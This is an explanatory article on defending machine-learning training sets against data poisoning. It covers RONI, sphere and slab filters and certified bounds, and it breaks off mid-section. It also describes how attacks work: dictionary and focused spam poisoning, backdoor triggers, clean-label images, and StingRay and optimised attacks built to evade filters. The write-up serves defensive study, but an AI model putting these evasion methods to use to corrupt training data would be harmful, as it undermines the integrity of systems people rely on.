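# Filtering poisoned training data: the RONI, slab, loss and k-NN defences and feature squeezing

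## Training-data poisoning and how a filter works

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model fails in a way that suits the attacker. This is possible because people who build models usually gather their training data from the web or from users. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that an outsider can leave corrupted data online and wait for a web scraper to collect it.

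A filter defends against poisoning by removing suspicious examples from the training set before the learning algorithm uses it. Researchers usually call this a data sanitization defence. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists it as one of six families of defence. The other five work on the training procedure, the finished model, or the inputs the model receives in use.

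### Poisoning a spam classifier

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source program that sorts email into spam, legitimate mail and "unsure". SpamBayes learns from messages already marked as spam or legitimate. Each message is an example, its mark is its label, and its words are its features, the measurable properties the program uses to decide. Because spam keeps changing, an organisation might retrain the program every week.

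An attacker can poison the training set by sending email, without breaking into any system. If the organisation retrains on all its incoming mail, whatever the attacker sends goes into the training set. If staff label the mail by hand, they will correctly mark the attacker's messages as spam, and the messages go in with that label. Even an organisation that retrains only on the program's mistakes is exposed, since the attacker may be able to write messages that the program misclassifies. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled the message body but not the headers, and that every attack message would enter the training set as spam.

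An attacker can poison the SpamBayes filter with messages full of words that ordinary mail uses. SpamBayes gives each word a spam score, which is the rate at which the word occurs in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and in legitimate mail (a smoothing step follows, but it matters little here). Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. If 101 attack messages containing the word are added to the spam, it occurs in 103 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.83. The same attack moves a more common word, with 50 occurrences in spam and 500 in legitimate mail, only from 0.09 to 0.23. Attack messages that each contain a whole dictionary raise the scores of all its words at once.

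In the experiment, adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 ordinary ones made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were built from 90,000 words common in Usenet discussion groups. They are the poisoned examples, the ordinary messages are the clean examples, and the poisoned fraction, ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, here about 1%. At a poisoned fraction of about 2%, the attack messages held 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set, so a crude check on length would have found them. Nelson and colleagues said that an attacker could adapt to such checks, and chose not to pursue the arms race.

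### What attackers want

The dictionary attack is indiscriminate, meaning that it aims to raise the model's error on ordinary inputs in general. Once the spam filter sends enough legitimate mail to the spam folder, users turn the filter off, and the spammer's messages get through.

A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a spam filter to block a rival's bid. The contractor sends spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees, so the filter learns to give those words high spam scores. With 100 such messages against an inbox of 5,000, and a 50% chance of guessing each word of the bid, the attack made the filter misclassify the bid 32% of the time. The filter still sorts other mail much as before, which makes this kind of attack hard to notice.

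In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For example, a spammer could get messages containing an odd phrase into the training set, labelled as legitimate mail, and later use the same phrase to get an advertisement delivered. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the later input. According to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require access to both.

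"Clean-label" describes the attacker's method, not the goal, so a targeted or backdoor attack can also be a clean-label attack. The attacker alters the inputs slightly but keeps their correct labels. In the image version Goldblum and colleagues describe, the attacker changes a picture of a dog by amounts too small to notice, until the model's internal representation of it is close to its representation of one particular cat. A model that learns from enough of these pictures will classify that cat as a dog. A person inspecting the training set would see only correctly labelled pictures of dogs.

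An indiscriminate attack raises the model's overall error. Targeted and backdoor attacks may barely change that error, so for these researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the desired output.

### Classifier, loss and error

Some of the most careful measurements of filters use a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the products, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the sum. With features x, weights θ and a label y of +1 or −1, the prediction is the sign of θᵀx.

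Training loss measures how badly a model fits its training examples, and training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Linear classifiers commonly use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·θᵀx), where θᵀx is the example's score and y is its label, +1 or −1. An example with a score of size 2 has a loss of 0 if it is on the correct side and 3 if it is on the wrong side, and the loss keeps growing as the example moves further onto the wrong side. A poisoner can therefore use extreme examples to influence the weights. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that a single poisoned example can in some cases change an undefended model arbitrarily.

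Test error is the share of examples, held back from training, that the model misclassifies. Indiscriminate attackers try to raise it, and defenders try to keep it low.

### The four steps

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, set out a procedure that a wide range of filters share:

1. Fit the detector. The defender computes some description of normal data. In a simple case this is the class centroid, the average feature vector of the examples that carry a given label.
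2. Score each example. The anomaly score might be the distance between the example and the centroid of its class.
3. Remove the examples whose score lies above a threshold. Defenders often choose the share to discard, such as the most anomalous 5% of each class, and let that determine the threshold.
4. Train the model on the rest.

Filtering assumes that a poisoned example which resembles the clean ones will do little to the model, so an attacker who wants an effect has to supply examples that stand out. This assumption is plausible for a single example but much less safe for a group that an attacker has placed together, and the optimised attacks of Koh and colleagues exploit this weakness.

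The idea of a separate cleaning stage comes from network security. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues wanted to train sensors that flag abnormal traffic, but the recorded traffic available for training contained attacks. The group, which had already proposed a cleaning stage in *Data Sanitization*, cut the recording into slices of three to five hours, trained a small model on each slice, and tested every packet against all the models. They removed any packet that too large a share of the models marked as abnormal, then trained the final sensor on the rest. In their tests, this raised the average detection rate fivefold.

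The method assumes that any one attack is rare and brief, so it contaminates only a few slices. With a cut-off at half the votes, an attack that contaminates half the slices or more can survive. Cretu and colleagues acknowledged that persistent attacks break the assumption, and proposed that separate sites exchange their models of abnormal traffic to catch such attacks. Later filters mostly dropped the slices and the voting, but they still depend on the poison being scarce and looking different from the rest of the data.

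### What a threshold costs

If a training set has 10,000 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones, ε is 3%. A filter that removes 5% of the 10,300 examples removes 515. Even if it catches all 300 poisoned examples, it also removes 215 clean ones, which are called false positives.

The filter leaves 9,785 examples in every case. What varies is how many of them are poisoned.

| Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed | Poisoned share of what remains |
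|---|---|---|
| 300 | 215 | 0% |
| 150 | 365 | 1.53% |
| 15 | 500 | 2.91% |
| 0 | 515 | 3.07% |

Before filtering, 2.91% of the training data was poisoned. A filter that removed 515 examples at random would remove 15 poisoned ones on average and leave that share unchanged. A filter that removed 515 clean examples and no poisoned ones would be worse than no filter, because the model would lose clean data and the poisoned share would rise to 3.07%.

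A filter that sets its threshold separately for each class can remove too few examples from one class and too many from another. Suppose the clean examples are 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and all 300 poisoned examples are labelled spam. If the filter removes five per cent of each class, it discards 265 of the 5,300 spam examples, so at least 35 poisoned examples survive however good the score is. It also discards 250 legitimate messages, although that class contains no poison.

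The false positives are the clean examples that look least typical, and whether the model can do without them depends on the data. The guarantees that Steinhardt and colleagues derive for their filters assume that it can. Koh and colleagues mention that an attacker might make this worse by placing poison so that the filter discards particularly useful clean examples, though their own attacks don't try to do this.

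Counting the poisoned examples a filter removes is not enough to evaluate it, because a few missed examples can do more damage than many. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for image-text training data, therefore measures the quality of the removal decisions separately from their effect on the trained model.

### Trusted data and suspect data

In the first step, the defender can fit the detector on a trusted set of examples they have verified. An attacker cannot influence a detector that depends only on such a set. It is easier and more common to fit the detector on the suspect training set itself, but then the poison helps define what counts as normal.

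How much it helps depends on the amount of poison. If the poisoned examples in a class all sit at distance d from the true centroid, they shift the computed centroid towards themselves by d·ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples in that class. The shift is about 3% of d at 3% poison and 23% at 30% poison.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that removes examples too far from their class centroid, using a linear classifier on images of handwritten 1s and 7s. When the filter used the true centroids, none of the attacks they tried raised test error above 4%, even with a poisoned fraction of 30%, and they derived an approximate upper bound of 7% for any attack. When the filter computed its centroids from the poisoned data, an attack with the same amount of poison raised test error to 40%. With less than about 5% poison, the danger was much smaller, and they could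 still certify that the classifier was robust.

In practice, a filter can only estimate the true centroids from a trusted set, and even one that uses the true centroids may not protect the model. On a set of film reviews, 3% poison raised test error from 12% to 23% despite such a filter. The reviews have a very large number of features, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, which allowed the attacker to do a lot of harm with points the filter accepts.

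### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the kind of model and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the finished system. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For filters, the crucial knowledge is which defence is in use. An adaptive attacker knows this and designs the poisoned examples to get past that defence.

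Research on filters tends to assume a very well-informed attacker. In their experiments, Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the defender's training procedure and even the test set, though they concede that a real attacker might not know all of this. Knowing the test set is more realistic than it sounds. Someone who wants a "fake news" classifier to pass every page from a certain website has chosen the test inputs and so knows them, while the defender does not.

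There are two reasons to be this generous to the attacker. The first is the security principle, which Steinhardt and colleagues trace to Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a defence should not depend on secrecy, because determined attackers can often work out how a system operates. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, likewise prefer to overestimate the attacker. The second is experimental evidence from Koh and colleagues. None of the existing attacks they tested got past the filters they considered, which alone would have suggested that filtering works. But the attacks they designed with the filters in mind raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%, with 3% poisoned data.

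Results against weaker attackers still have some value, because some real attackers will not study the defence. But the results apply only to those attackers, and a defender can rarely choose which kind of attacker to face.

### Five defences

RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) trains a model with and without an example and compares the accuracy of the two versions. The slab defence measures how far an example lies from its class centroid along the line joining the two centroids, and defenders usually pair it with the sphere defence, which measures the distance in all directions. The loss defence trains a model on all the data and scores each example by how badly the model fits it. The k-NN defences compare an example with its nearest neighbours in the data. Feature squeezing coarsens the inputs, for instance by reducing the number of shades a pixel can take, whereas the other four defences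 remove examples.

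## RONI: testing what each example does to accuracy

RONI scores a training example by how it changes the model's accuracy, whereas most filters score it by how unusual it looks. Nelson and colleagues proposed the method as a defence against their own attacks on SpamBayes.

RONI is attractive mainly because the defender doesn't need to know in advance what poisoned examples look like. But it can only detect damage that a single example does on its own, and only if that damage shows up on the data the defender chose to test.

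### The procedure

For each candidate example, the defender takes five steps:

1. Draw a random training set T and a separate random validation set V from labelled data, leaving the candidate out of both.
2. Train one model on T and another on T plus the candidate.
3. Count how many examples in V each model classifies correctly.
4. Repeat with several fresh draws of T and V, and average the change in the count.
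5. Reject the candidate if the average loss exceeds a threshold.

With n draws, the impact of a candidate x is

impact(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [A(Tᵢ + x, Vᵢ) − A(Tᵢ, Vᵢ)]

where A(T, V) is the accuracy on V of a model trained on T. A harmful example has a negative impact.

Suppose each validation set holds 25 legitimate messages. Over five draws, the models trained without the candidate correctly classify 21, 22, 20, 23 and 21 of them. With the candidate added, the counts fall to 14, 15, 14, 15 and 14. The average loss is 7 messages, so a defender with a threshold of 5.5 rejects the candidate. A single draw could be misleading, because the effect of one message depends on which others are in T.

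The test is more sensitive when T is small. For example, a word that occurs in a tenth of legitimate mail and in no spam has an unsmoothed spam score of 0. Adding one dictionary message labelled as spam raises that score to 0.48 if T holds ten legitimate and ten spam messages, but to only 0.002 if T holds 5,000 of each.

### Tests on a spam filter

Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 20 messages and validation sets of 50, half of them spam, and averaged the results over five draws. They tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the model classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 therefore catches all the attack messages and none of the ordinary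 spam.

The gap between attack messages and ordinary ones is narrower than that perfect score suggests. With about 25 legitimate messages in each validation set, the most harmful ordinary message made the filter misclassify about 18% of them, and the least harmful dictionary message about 27%. A defender also has to choose the threshold before knowing which messages are attacks. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and planned a larger one.

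Two years later the same group ran a larger test, with training and validation sets of 100 messages drawn from an inbox of about 1,000. This time they set the threshold from the data by measuring the impact of 50 messages from the inbox, and rejected any new message whose impact was more than three standard deviations below the median of those 50. RONI again caught every dictionary message, and each had an impact more than five standard deviations from the median.

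In the larger test, with no attack under way, RONI rejected 2.8% of legitimate mail and 3.1% of spam. After training on the rest, SpamBayes recognised 95% of legitimate messages, down from 97%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%. Apparently, some ordinary spam does more harm than good as training data. The researchers also described a risk they could not quantify. RONI may reject the first correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam because they look so unlike the old kind, which would delay SpamBayes in learning to recognise it.

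RONI did badly against focused attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular future message blocked. In the first test it could not distinguish the attack messages from ordinary spam. In the second it removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words in the target message, and 25% when the attacker knew every word. In the latter case, the filter still classified only 21% of the target messages as legitimate, compared with none without RONI.

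### Attacks that barely move the measured accuracy

The focused attack changes how the filter classifies a message that has not arrived yet. RONI misses the attack because its validation set probably contains nothing much like that message, so a defender who looks only at overall accuracy will keep the poison. RONI misses backdoor attacks for the same reason, since an ordinary validation set contains no examples with the trigger.

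Poison can also work collectively, with each example doing too little to measure. Suppose 300 poisoned examples together lower accuracy by 20 percentage points. That is 0.067 points each on average. In a validation set of 1,000 messages, one message is worth 0.1 points, so the average poisoned example changes less than one verdict. (This average is only an illustration, because the effects do not add up exactly. The first hundred examples may do nothing and the next hundred a great deal.)

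In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put 50 images with a backdoor trigger into a training set of 50,000. They trained models on random subsets of it and recorded each model's confidence in the attacker's label for a test image. Dropping a random half of the training data made no difference to that confidence. The remaining half contains about 25 of the poisoned images, so 25 evidently worked as well as 50. Removing any one poisoned image from the full set would then change almost nothing, and a defender who tested the images one at a time against the rest would keep all 50.

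RONI's small training sets make the effect of each example easier to detect, because one example counts for more among 20 than among 50,000. This helps only if the model can learn the task from so little data, and many models can't.

### Starting from clean data

RONI tests each candidate against a model trained on other data, so that other data needs to be clean. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two situations. When a defender retrains an existing spam filter on a new batch of mail, the old mail may well be clean, and RONI can test the new messages against it. When the defender is training for the first time, the poison may be anywhere in the data. To apply the same idea, the defender would have to guess which subset is clean, and the number of possible subsets is enormous.

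The chance of drawing a poison-free set falls quickly as the set or the poisoned share of the pool grows. If 1% of the pool is poisoned, a random set of 20 messages is free of poison 82% of the time, and a set of 50 about 61% of the time. If 10% is poisoned, the figures are 12% and 0.5%. Poison in the training draw damages the model before the candidate is added, so the candidate may seem less harmful than it would with a clean training draw. Mislabelled poison in the validation draw is worse, because a model that has learned the attack is scored as correct on those messages.

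Verified data would solve this, but Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with plenty of it could train on that data alone.

RONI can also result in a larger error than using no defence. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tests RONI on regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, against attackers who use optimisation to choose poisoned points that raise the error. RONI did not work consistently against these attacks. The paper reports a mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and true values) 18.11% higher with RONI than with no defence.

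### The cost of retraining

A defender with 50,000 training examples and a model that takes ten minutes to train needs 500,000 minutes, or about 347 days, to test each example once. Averaging over five random training sets takes nearly five years. The runs are independent, so a defender with 347 machines could finish a single pass in a day, but few defenders would use that much computing on filtering.

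Even with SpamBayes, which trains quickly because it only counts words, RONI made training about a hundred times slower in the larger spam test, though the code had not been optimised. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) gives the computation needed to retrain once per example as a reason to look for other methods. The paper's own method for finding mislabelled poison, which belongs with the loss defences, needs only two fits on a set of 1,000 examples, while RONI needs 1,000 fits.

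Drawing smaller training sets makes each run faster and each example's effect larger, but Müller and colleagues warn that a model trained on few examples with many features can overfit, learning accidents of the sample instead of the general pattern. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) had this problem in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* when they tried RONI on a detector of malicious Android apps that used more than 545,000 features. RONI often failed to find subsets that gave a good enough starting classifier. They didn't run it on an image classifier, because that would have meant training more than 50,000 neural networks for each threshold they wanted to try.

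### Targeted RONI

If a targeted attack leaves overall accuracy alone, the obvious remedy is to measure the target instead. Suciu and colleagues built a version that does this, called targeted RONI or tRONI. It starts from an input that the finished model has misclassified, and searches for the training examples responsible:

1. Draw several small random subsets of the training data, and keep only subsets whose models classify the target correctly.
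2. Add the candidate example to each subset and train again.
3. Count how many of the new models now misclassify the target.
4. Reject the candidate if that share exceeds the threshold.
5. After going through all the examples, lower the threshold and go through the remaining ones again.

The threshold starts high so that the defence removes the worst examples first. It then falls gradually to find subtler poison in the cleaner data that remains. Suciu and colleagues lowered the threshold the same way in ordinary RONI, and ran it without a clean validation set, which they thought more realistic.

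Targeted RONI requires the defender to know the attacker's target. A company that has just found out that its detector passed a piece of malware knows the target, and the method may identify which training data to throw away. But a company that wants to clean its data before training would have to guess which of all possible inputs the attacker cares about. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) also makes this objection.

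### The StingRay attack

Suciu and colleagues also designed StingRay, an attack that exploits the fact that RONI tests examples one at a time. The attacker starts with ordinary examples that already have the label the attacker wants the model to give the target, and adds a few of the target's features to each. The attacker then estimates how much damage each altered example does alone, in effect running the RONI test, and submits only those that do little. Different examples get different features, so the model learns to mislabel the target from the whole group.

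The researchers tested it on four systems: an image classifier, the Android malware detector, a model that uses Twitter posts to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit, and a model that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each system. The last two columns of the table show the share of successful attacks that each defence undid.

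| System | Average number of poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Undone by RONI | Undone by targeted RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 16 | 70% | too costly to run | too costly to run |
| Malware detector | 77 | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Exploit predictor | 7 | 6% | 0% | 40% |
| Breach predictor | 18 | 34% | timed out | 20% |

Ordinary RONI undid none of the attacks on the two systems where it ran, which fits the attack's design. However, the malware figures cover only the 97 successful attacks for which RONI finished in time.

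Targeted RONI did better, but theResulting loss of performance varied widely. The cleaned malware and breach models kept 96% or more of their original performance. The exploit predictor, where the defence looks most successful, kept only 67%. The 40% is also partly due to the attacker's difficulties. The attacker could post tweets but could not edit the public databases that supply the other features, which probably explains why only 6% of the attacks worked before the defence was applied. Each attack used few poisoned examples, and each example had a larger impact than the attacker had estimated.

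When Suciu and colleagues lowered the threshold on the malware detector, both versions of RONI caught more of the poison, including some examples that the attacker had judged safe after underestimating their impact from a sample of the training data. But a lower threshold also produces more false positives, and the attacker can respond by making each example weaker and sending more of them. Each time the defender lowers the threshold again, it loses more clean data, while the attacker only has to supply extra examples. How hard that is depends on the system. Adding apps to a malware data set may be easy, but getting 18 organisations onto blacklists is presumably not.

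The voting method of Cretu and colleagues, which trains small models on separate slices of time, undid 55% of the attacks on the breach predictor, more than targeted RONI did, and left the model with 91% of its performance. The method suits the breach predictor, whose features record events over time, but it rejected the malware detector's entire training set.

### Testing whole clients in federated learning

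In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model on their own data and send a central server only their changes to the model, called updates. The server never sees the training examples, so it cannot filter them, but it can apply the idea behind RONI to the updates. Under a rule called error-rate rejection, the server combines the updates with and without each client's contribution, compares the error of the two combined models on held-out data, and drops the updates that raise the error most. This avoids most of the computation RONI requires, because the clients have already done the training and the server only has to combine the updates and test the resulting models.

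RONI is hard to use in federated learning because honest clients can differ widely from one another. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) tested it on a model that recognises handwritten digits. Each honest client held an unrepresentative part of the data, and one attacker controlled several fake clients, known as sybils. The server scored each update on 10,000 validation examples with all digits evenly represented, and a score below zero meant rejection. Every client except the honest one holding the digit 1 scored below zero in every round.

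A client that has seen only one digit will push the shared model towards that digit, which lowers accuracy on the other nine. Its update looks harmful on a balanced validation set even though its data is correct and necessary for training. So a server that followed the rule would have thrown out nearly all the honest clients along with the attacker. A more lenient threshold would keep the honest clients but might also let in the poisoned updates.

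### Estimating influence with fewer models

RONI takes a lot of compute, and single examples have tiny effects on accuracy. Both are reasons to consider data attribution, which studies how much each training example contributes to something a model does. A defender could use estimates of these contributions as anomaly scores.

Influence functions approximate the effect of removing one example from the full training set and retraining, without the retraining. This avoids most of the computation but doesn't solve the problem of collective poison. In the experiment with 50 poisoned images, the effect of removing one example was close to zero, so even a perfect estimate would have missed the poison.

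Lin and colleagues therefore measure each example's effect on training sets of many different sizes. They define the average marginal effect of example n as

AMEₙ = E[U(S + n) − U(S)]

where S is a random subset of the other examples and U(S) is the behaviour of interest in a model trained on S, for instance its confidence in a particular wrong label. E stands for the average over random subsets. RONI's impact score is the same kind of average, taken at a single subset size and with accuracy as the behaviour. Varying the size matters because nobody knows beforehand where the effect will show. With the 50 poisoned images, it appeared in subsets holding between 10% and 50% of the data.

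Computing this separately for every example would take even more computation than RONI. Lin and colleagues reduce the computation by using each trained model to learn about all the examples at once. They draw a probability p, include each example in a subset with that probability, train a model on the subset and record the behaviour. After many rounds, they fit a regression that predicts the behaviour from the list of included examples. An example gets a large coefficient if the misprediction tends to occur when it is included. They use LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, because they assume that only a few examples matter. The number of models they need grows with k·log N, where N is the number of training examples and k is the number that matter.

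A large coefficient can still arise by chance. To account for this, the researchers add a dummy variable for every example, set by a coin toss that doesn't affect which examples go into the subset. Any coefficient a dummy receives is noise, so comparing the real coefficients with the dummy ones shows how high to set the threshold for a chosen rate of false discoveries.

To look for the 50 poisoned images among 50,000, the method needed about 12,500 models, a quarter of what RONI would need for one pass. It found 54% of the poisoned images, and 97% of the images it selected were poisoned. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on each subset instead of starting from scratch, they could train about 18,700 models and found 87% of the poisoned images, with nearly the same precision. Grouping the data reduces the work further. In ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs, they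 treated all the images from each web source as a unit and planted poison in five of the 5,025 sources. With about 740 models, they found 78% of the poisoned sources without flagging a clean one.

These results are much better than RONI's on poison that works collectively, but the experiments used existing attacks that nobody had adapted to the method. Like targeted RONI, the detection experiments also started from an input that the model was known to misclassify. One set of trained models can be reused for many such inputs, which makes the method practical for investigating a series of complaints, but it doesn't show a defender where to look before the first complaint arrives.

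Partial detection may not be enough either. Finding 54% of 50 poisoned images leaves 23 in the training set. In the experiment with random halves of the data, about 25 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work at full strength, although half of the clean images were missing too. A defender who uses attribution as a filter should therefore retrain after removing the suspected images and check whether the model still makes the same mistake.

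## Sphere and slab defences: distance from the class centres

The sphere and slab defences need only the class centroids and simple arithmetic on the features, whereas RONI has to train several models to score a single example. Both defences make the usual assumption that harmful examples stand out, in this case by lying far from their class centroid.

How well the sphere and slab defences work depends on whether the centroids are computed from clean data, and on how far apart the classes are relative to the size of the region where poisoned points can pass the filter.

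### The two scores

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the centroids of the positive and negative classes, and let μ_y be the centroid for the label y that an example x carries. The scores are

sphere score = ‖x − μ_y‖

slab score = |⟨μ₊ − μ₋, x − μ_y⟩|

The double bars stand for straight-line, or L2, distance, so researchers also call the sphere defence the L2 defence. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching features and adds the results. The slab score therefore equals the example's distance from its centroid along the line joining the two centroids, multiplied by the distance between the centroids. The sphere defence accepts everything inside a ball around the centroid, and the slab defence accepts everything between two parallel planes.

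Suppose the centroids are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the sphere has radius 3 and the slab limit is 10. The centroids are 4 apart, so the slab defence keeps an example only if it is within 10/4 = 2.5 of its class centroid, measured along the line through both centroids. The table shows three examples labelled positive.

| Example | Sphere score | Slab score | Removed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 5 | 0 | sphere only |
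| (−0.8, 0) | 2.8 | 11.2 | slab only |
| (−0.5, 1.5) | 2.9 | 10 | neither |

The slab defence keeps the example at (2, 5) because it differs from its centroid only in the direction perpendicular to the line between the centroids. The sphere defence keeps the example at (−0.8, 0), even though it lies on the negative side of the midpoint, because it measures only distance from the centroid, and 2.8 is not unusually far. Defenders usually use the two together because each can catch examples that the other misses.

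Even together, the two filters don't fully constrain an attacker. For a model with weights (1, 0), which classifies by the first feature alone, an attacker facing no filter can supply examples with arbitrarily large hinge loss. The sphere caps the loss at 2, and both filters together cap it at 1.5, which still allows poisoned examples on the wrong side of the boundary.

The slab defence measures distance along the line between the class centroids, which is often close to the direction of a linear classifier's learned weights. Its scores are therefore similar to those of the loss defence, but the defender can compute them without training a model.

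### Why many features weaken the sphere

Ordinary examples lie far from their centroid when the data has many features, because small differences add up. With 10,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1, a typical example lies about √10,000 = 100 from its centroid. If the two centroids are 8 apart and an attacker shifts a typical positive example by 8 towards the negative class, its position along the line between the centroids becomes that of a typical negative example. Its distance from the positive centroid rises only to √(100² + 8²), or about 100.3.

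If the features follow normal distributions, the distances of clean examples have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a rise of 0.3 is too small to stand out. Along the line between the class centres, clean examples have a standard deviation of 1. The shift that causes the rise is eight standard deviations on that line, and the slab defence catches it easily.

An attacker who writes an example from scratch can do more damage. Setting the other features to their class averages removes the ordinary variation that would add to the example's distance from the class centre. The example can then move 100 along the line between the classes before it leaves a sphere of radius 100. The slab prevents this too, but it does not limit movement in the remaining 9,999 directions. The sphere allows a displacement of 100 in any one of those, although clean examples rarely go beyond 3. Poison placed that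 far out can teach the model to rely on features unrelated to the label.

### Bounding the damage from any attack

A defender can test a filter against known attacks, but a new attack may do more damage. Steinhardt and colleagues wanted an upper bound on the damage that any attack could do against a given filter. Their attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and can add up to εn examples to the n clean ones but cannot alter existing examples. They call the set of examples that the filter accepts the feasible set, F.

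The bound follows from the fact that training chooses the weights with the smallest total loss. Suppose the defender can find one model θ with a small loss on the clean data and a small loss on every example in F. Whatever poison the attacker picks, the total loss of θ stays low, and the trained model's total loss can't be higher than that. The quantity to compute is

U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε · (largest loss of θ on any example in F)

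In the two-feature example, the model with weights (1, 0) had a maximum loss of 1.5 on points that pass both filters. If its average loss on the clean data is 0.02, then U is 0.065 at 3% poison and 0.47 at 30%. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so an average loss of 0.065 means the model misclassifies at most 6.5% of the examples.

The full argument links this quantity to the test loss:

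1. The test loss is approximately the average training loss on the clean data.
2. That is at most the loss on the clean data and the surviving poison together, still divided by n, because no example has a negative loss.
3. The filter also removes some clean examples. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that putting them back would change little.
4. The attacker now wants to choose poison from F so that even the best-fitting model has a high total loss. The highest value the attacker can reach is the minimax loss, M = max over poison in F of min over θ of (1/n) · (total loss of θ on clean data and poison).
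5. For any θ, M is at most U(θ).

To get the tightest bound, the defender searches for the θ with the smallest U. The algorithm starts from a model with zero weights and repeats three steps εn times. It finds the example in F with the largest loss under the current model, records the model's U if it is the lowest so far, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the clean data and that example.

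The lowest recorded U is the upper bound. The list of worst examples is a complete attack of exactly the permitted size, so training on it gives a loss that an attacker can achieve, and M must lie between this loss and the bound. If the two are close, the bound is nearly exact and no attack can raise the training loss much above what this one achieves. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap is no larger than the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse per round its successive models did than the best single model would have done. With a convex loss such as the hinge loss, the average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

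The certificate assumes that the approximations in steps 1 and 3 hold. Step 1 fails if the attacker can make the model overfit, with a low loss on the clean training data and a high loss on new data. The defender can limit overfitting by keeping the weights small. If ρ is the largest allowed length of the weight vector and R the largest length of an input, the two losses differ by at most ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/2n)) with probability 1 − δ. For 13,007 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.028ρR.

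Step 3 is harder to check, because it fails whenever the filter removes clean examples that the model needs. Steinhardt and colleagues mention, for instance, a threshold that removes 30% of the data, and a filter that strict could well remove some of these.

The defender also needs data known to be clean to run the algorithm, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess a filter at the design stage. It offers no guarantee for a deployed system whose training data may already contain poison. The bound does not carry over to neural networks either, because their losses are not convex.

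### Results on images and text

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to the sphere and slab defences together, using datasets that included MNIST-1-7, Dogfish and IMDB. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with 784 pixels each. Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from an existing image network. IMDB has 25,000 reviews, with a feature for each of 89,527 words.

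| Data set | Centroids | Poisoned fraction | Test error without poison | Highest test error reached | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 12% | 23% | far above the attack |
| MNIST-1-7 | from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% | none useful |
| Dogfish | from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% | none useful |

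On both image sets, when the defence used the true centroids, the training loss that the attack achieved almost matched the upper bound, so the attack was close to the strongest possible by this measure. Two simpler attacks did less damage. Copying clean examples with the opposite label was too weak, and adjusting the poison step by step to raise the test loss seemed to get stuck on poor solutions. The strongest attack put most of its poison close to a single point on the edge of the feasible set, and a filter that scores examples one at a time cannot detect this clustering.

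The attack on IMDB nearly doubled the error, to 23%, with only 750 poisoned reviews. The many irrelevant words help the attacker. The classes also lie close together, so the two filters exclude little that would be useful to the attack. Text does restrict the attacker to whole-number word counts. Steinhardt and colleagues first let the poison take fractional values and then rounded them at random to whole numbers. The rounding may have weakened the attack, so 23% could understate the danger. The upper bound allowed fractional values throughout, which is one reason it lies so far above the error the attack achieved.

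### How poison rotates the slab

When a defender computes the centroids from suspect data, poisoned points shift their class's centroid towards themselves. In the slab defence, they can also change the direction along which the filter measures distance.

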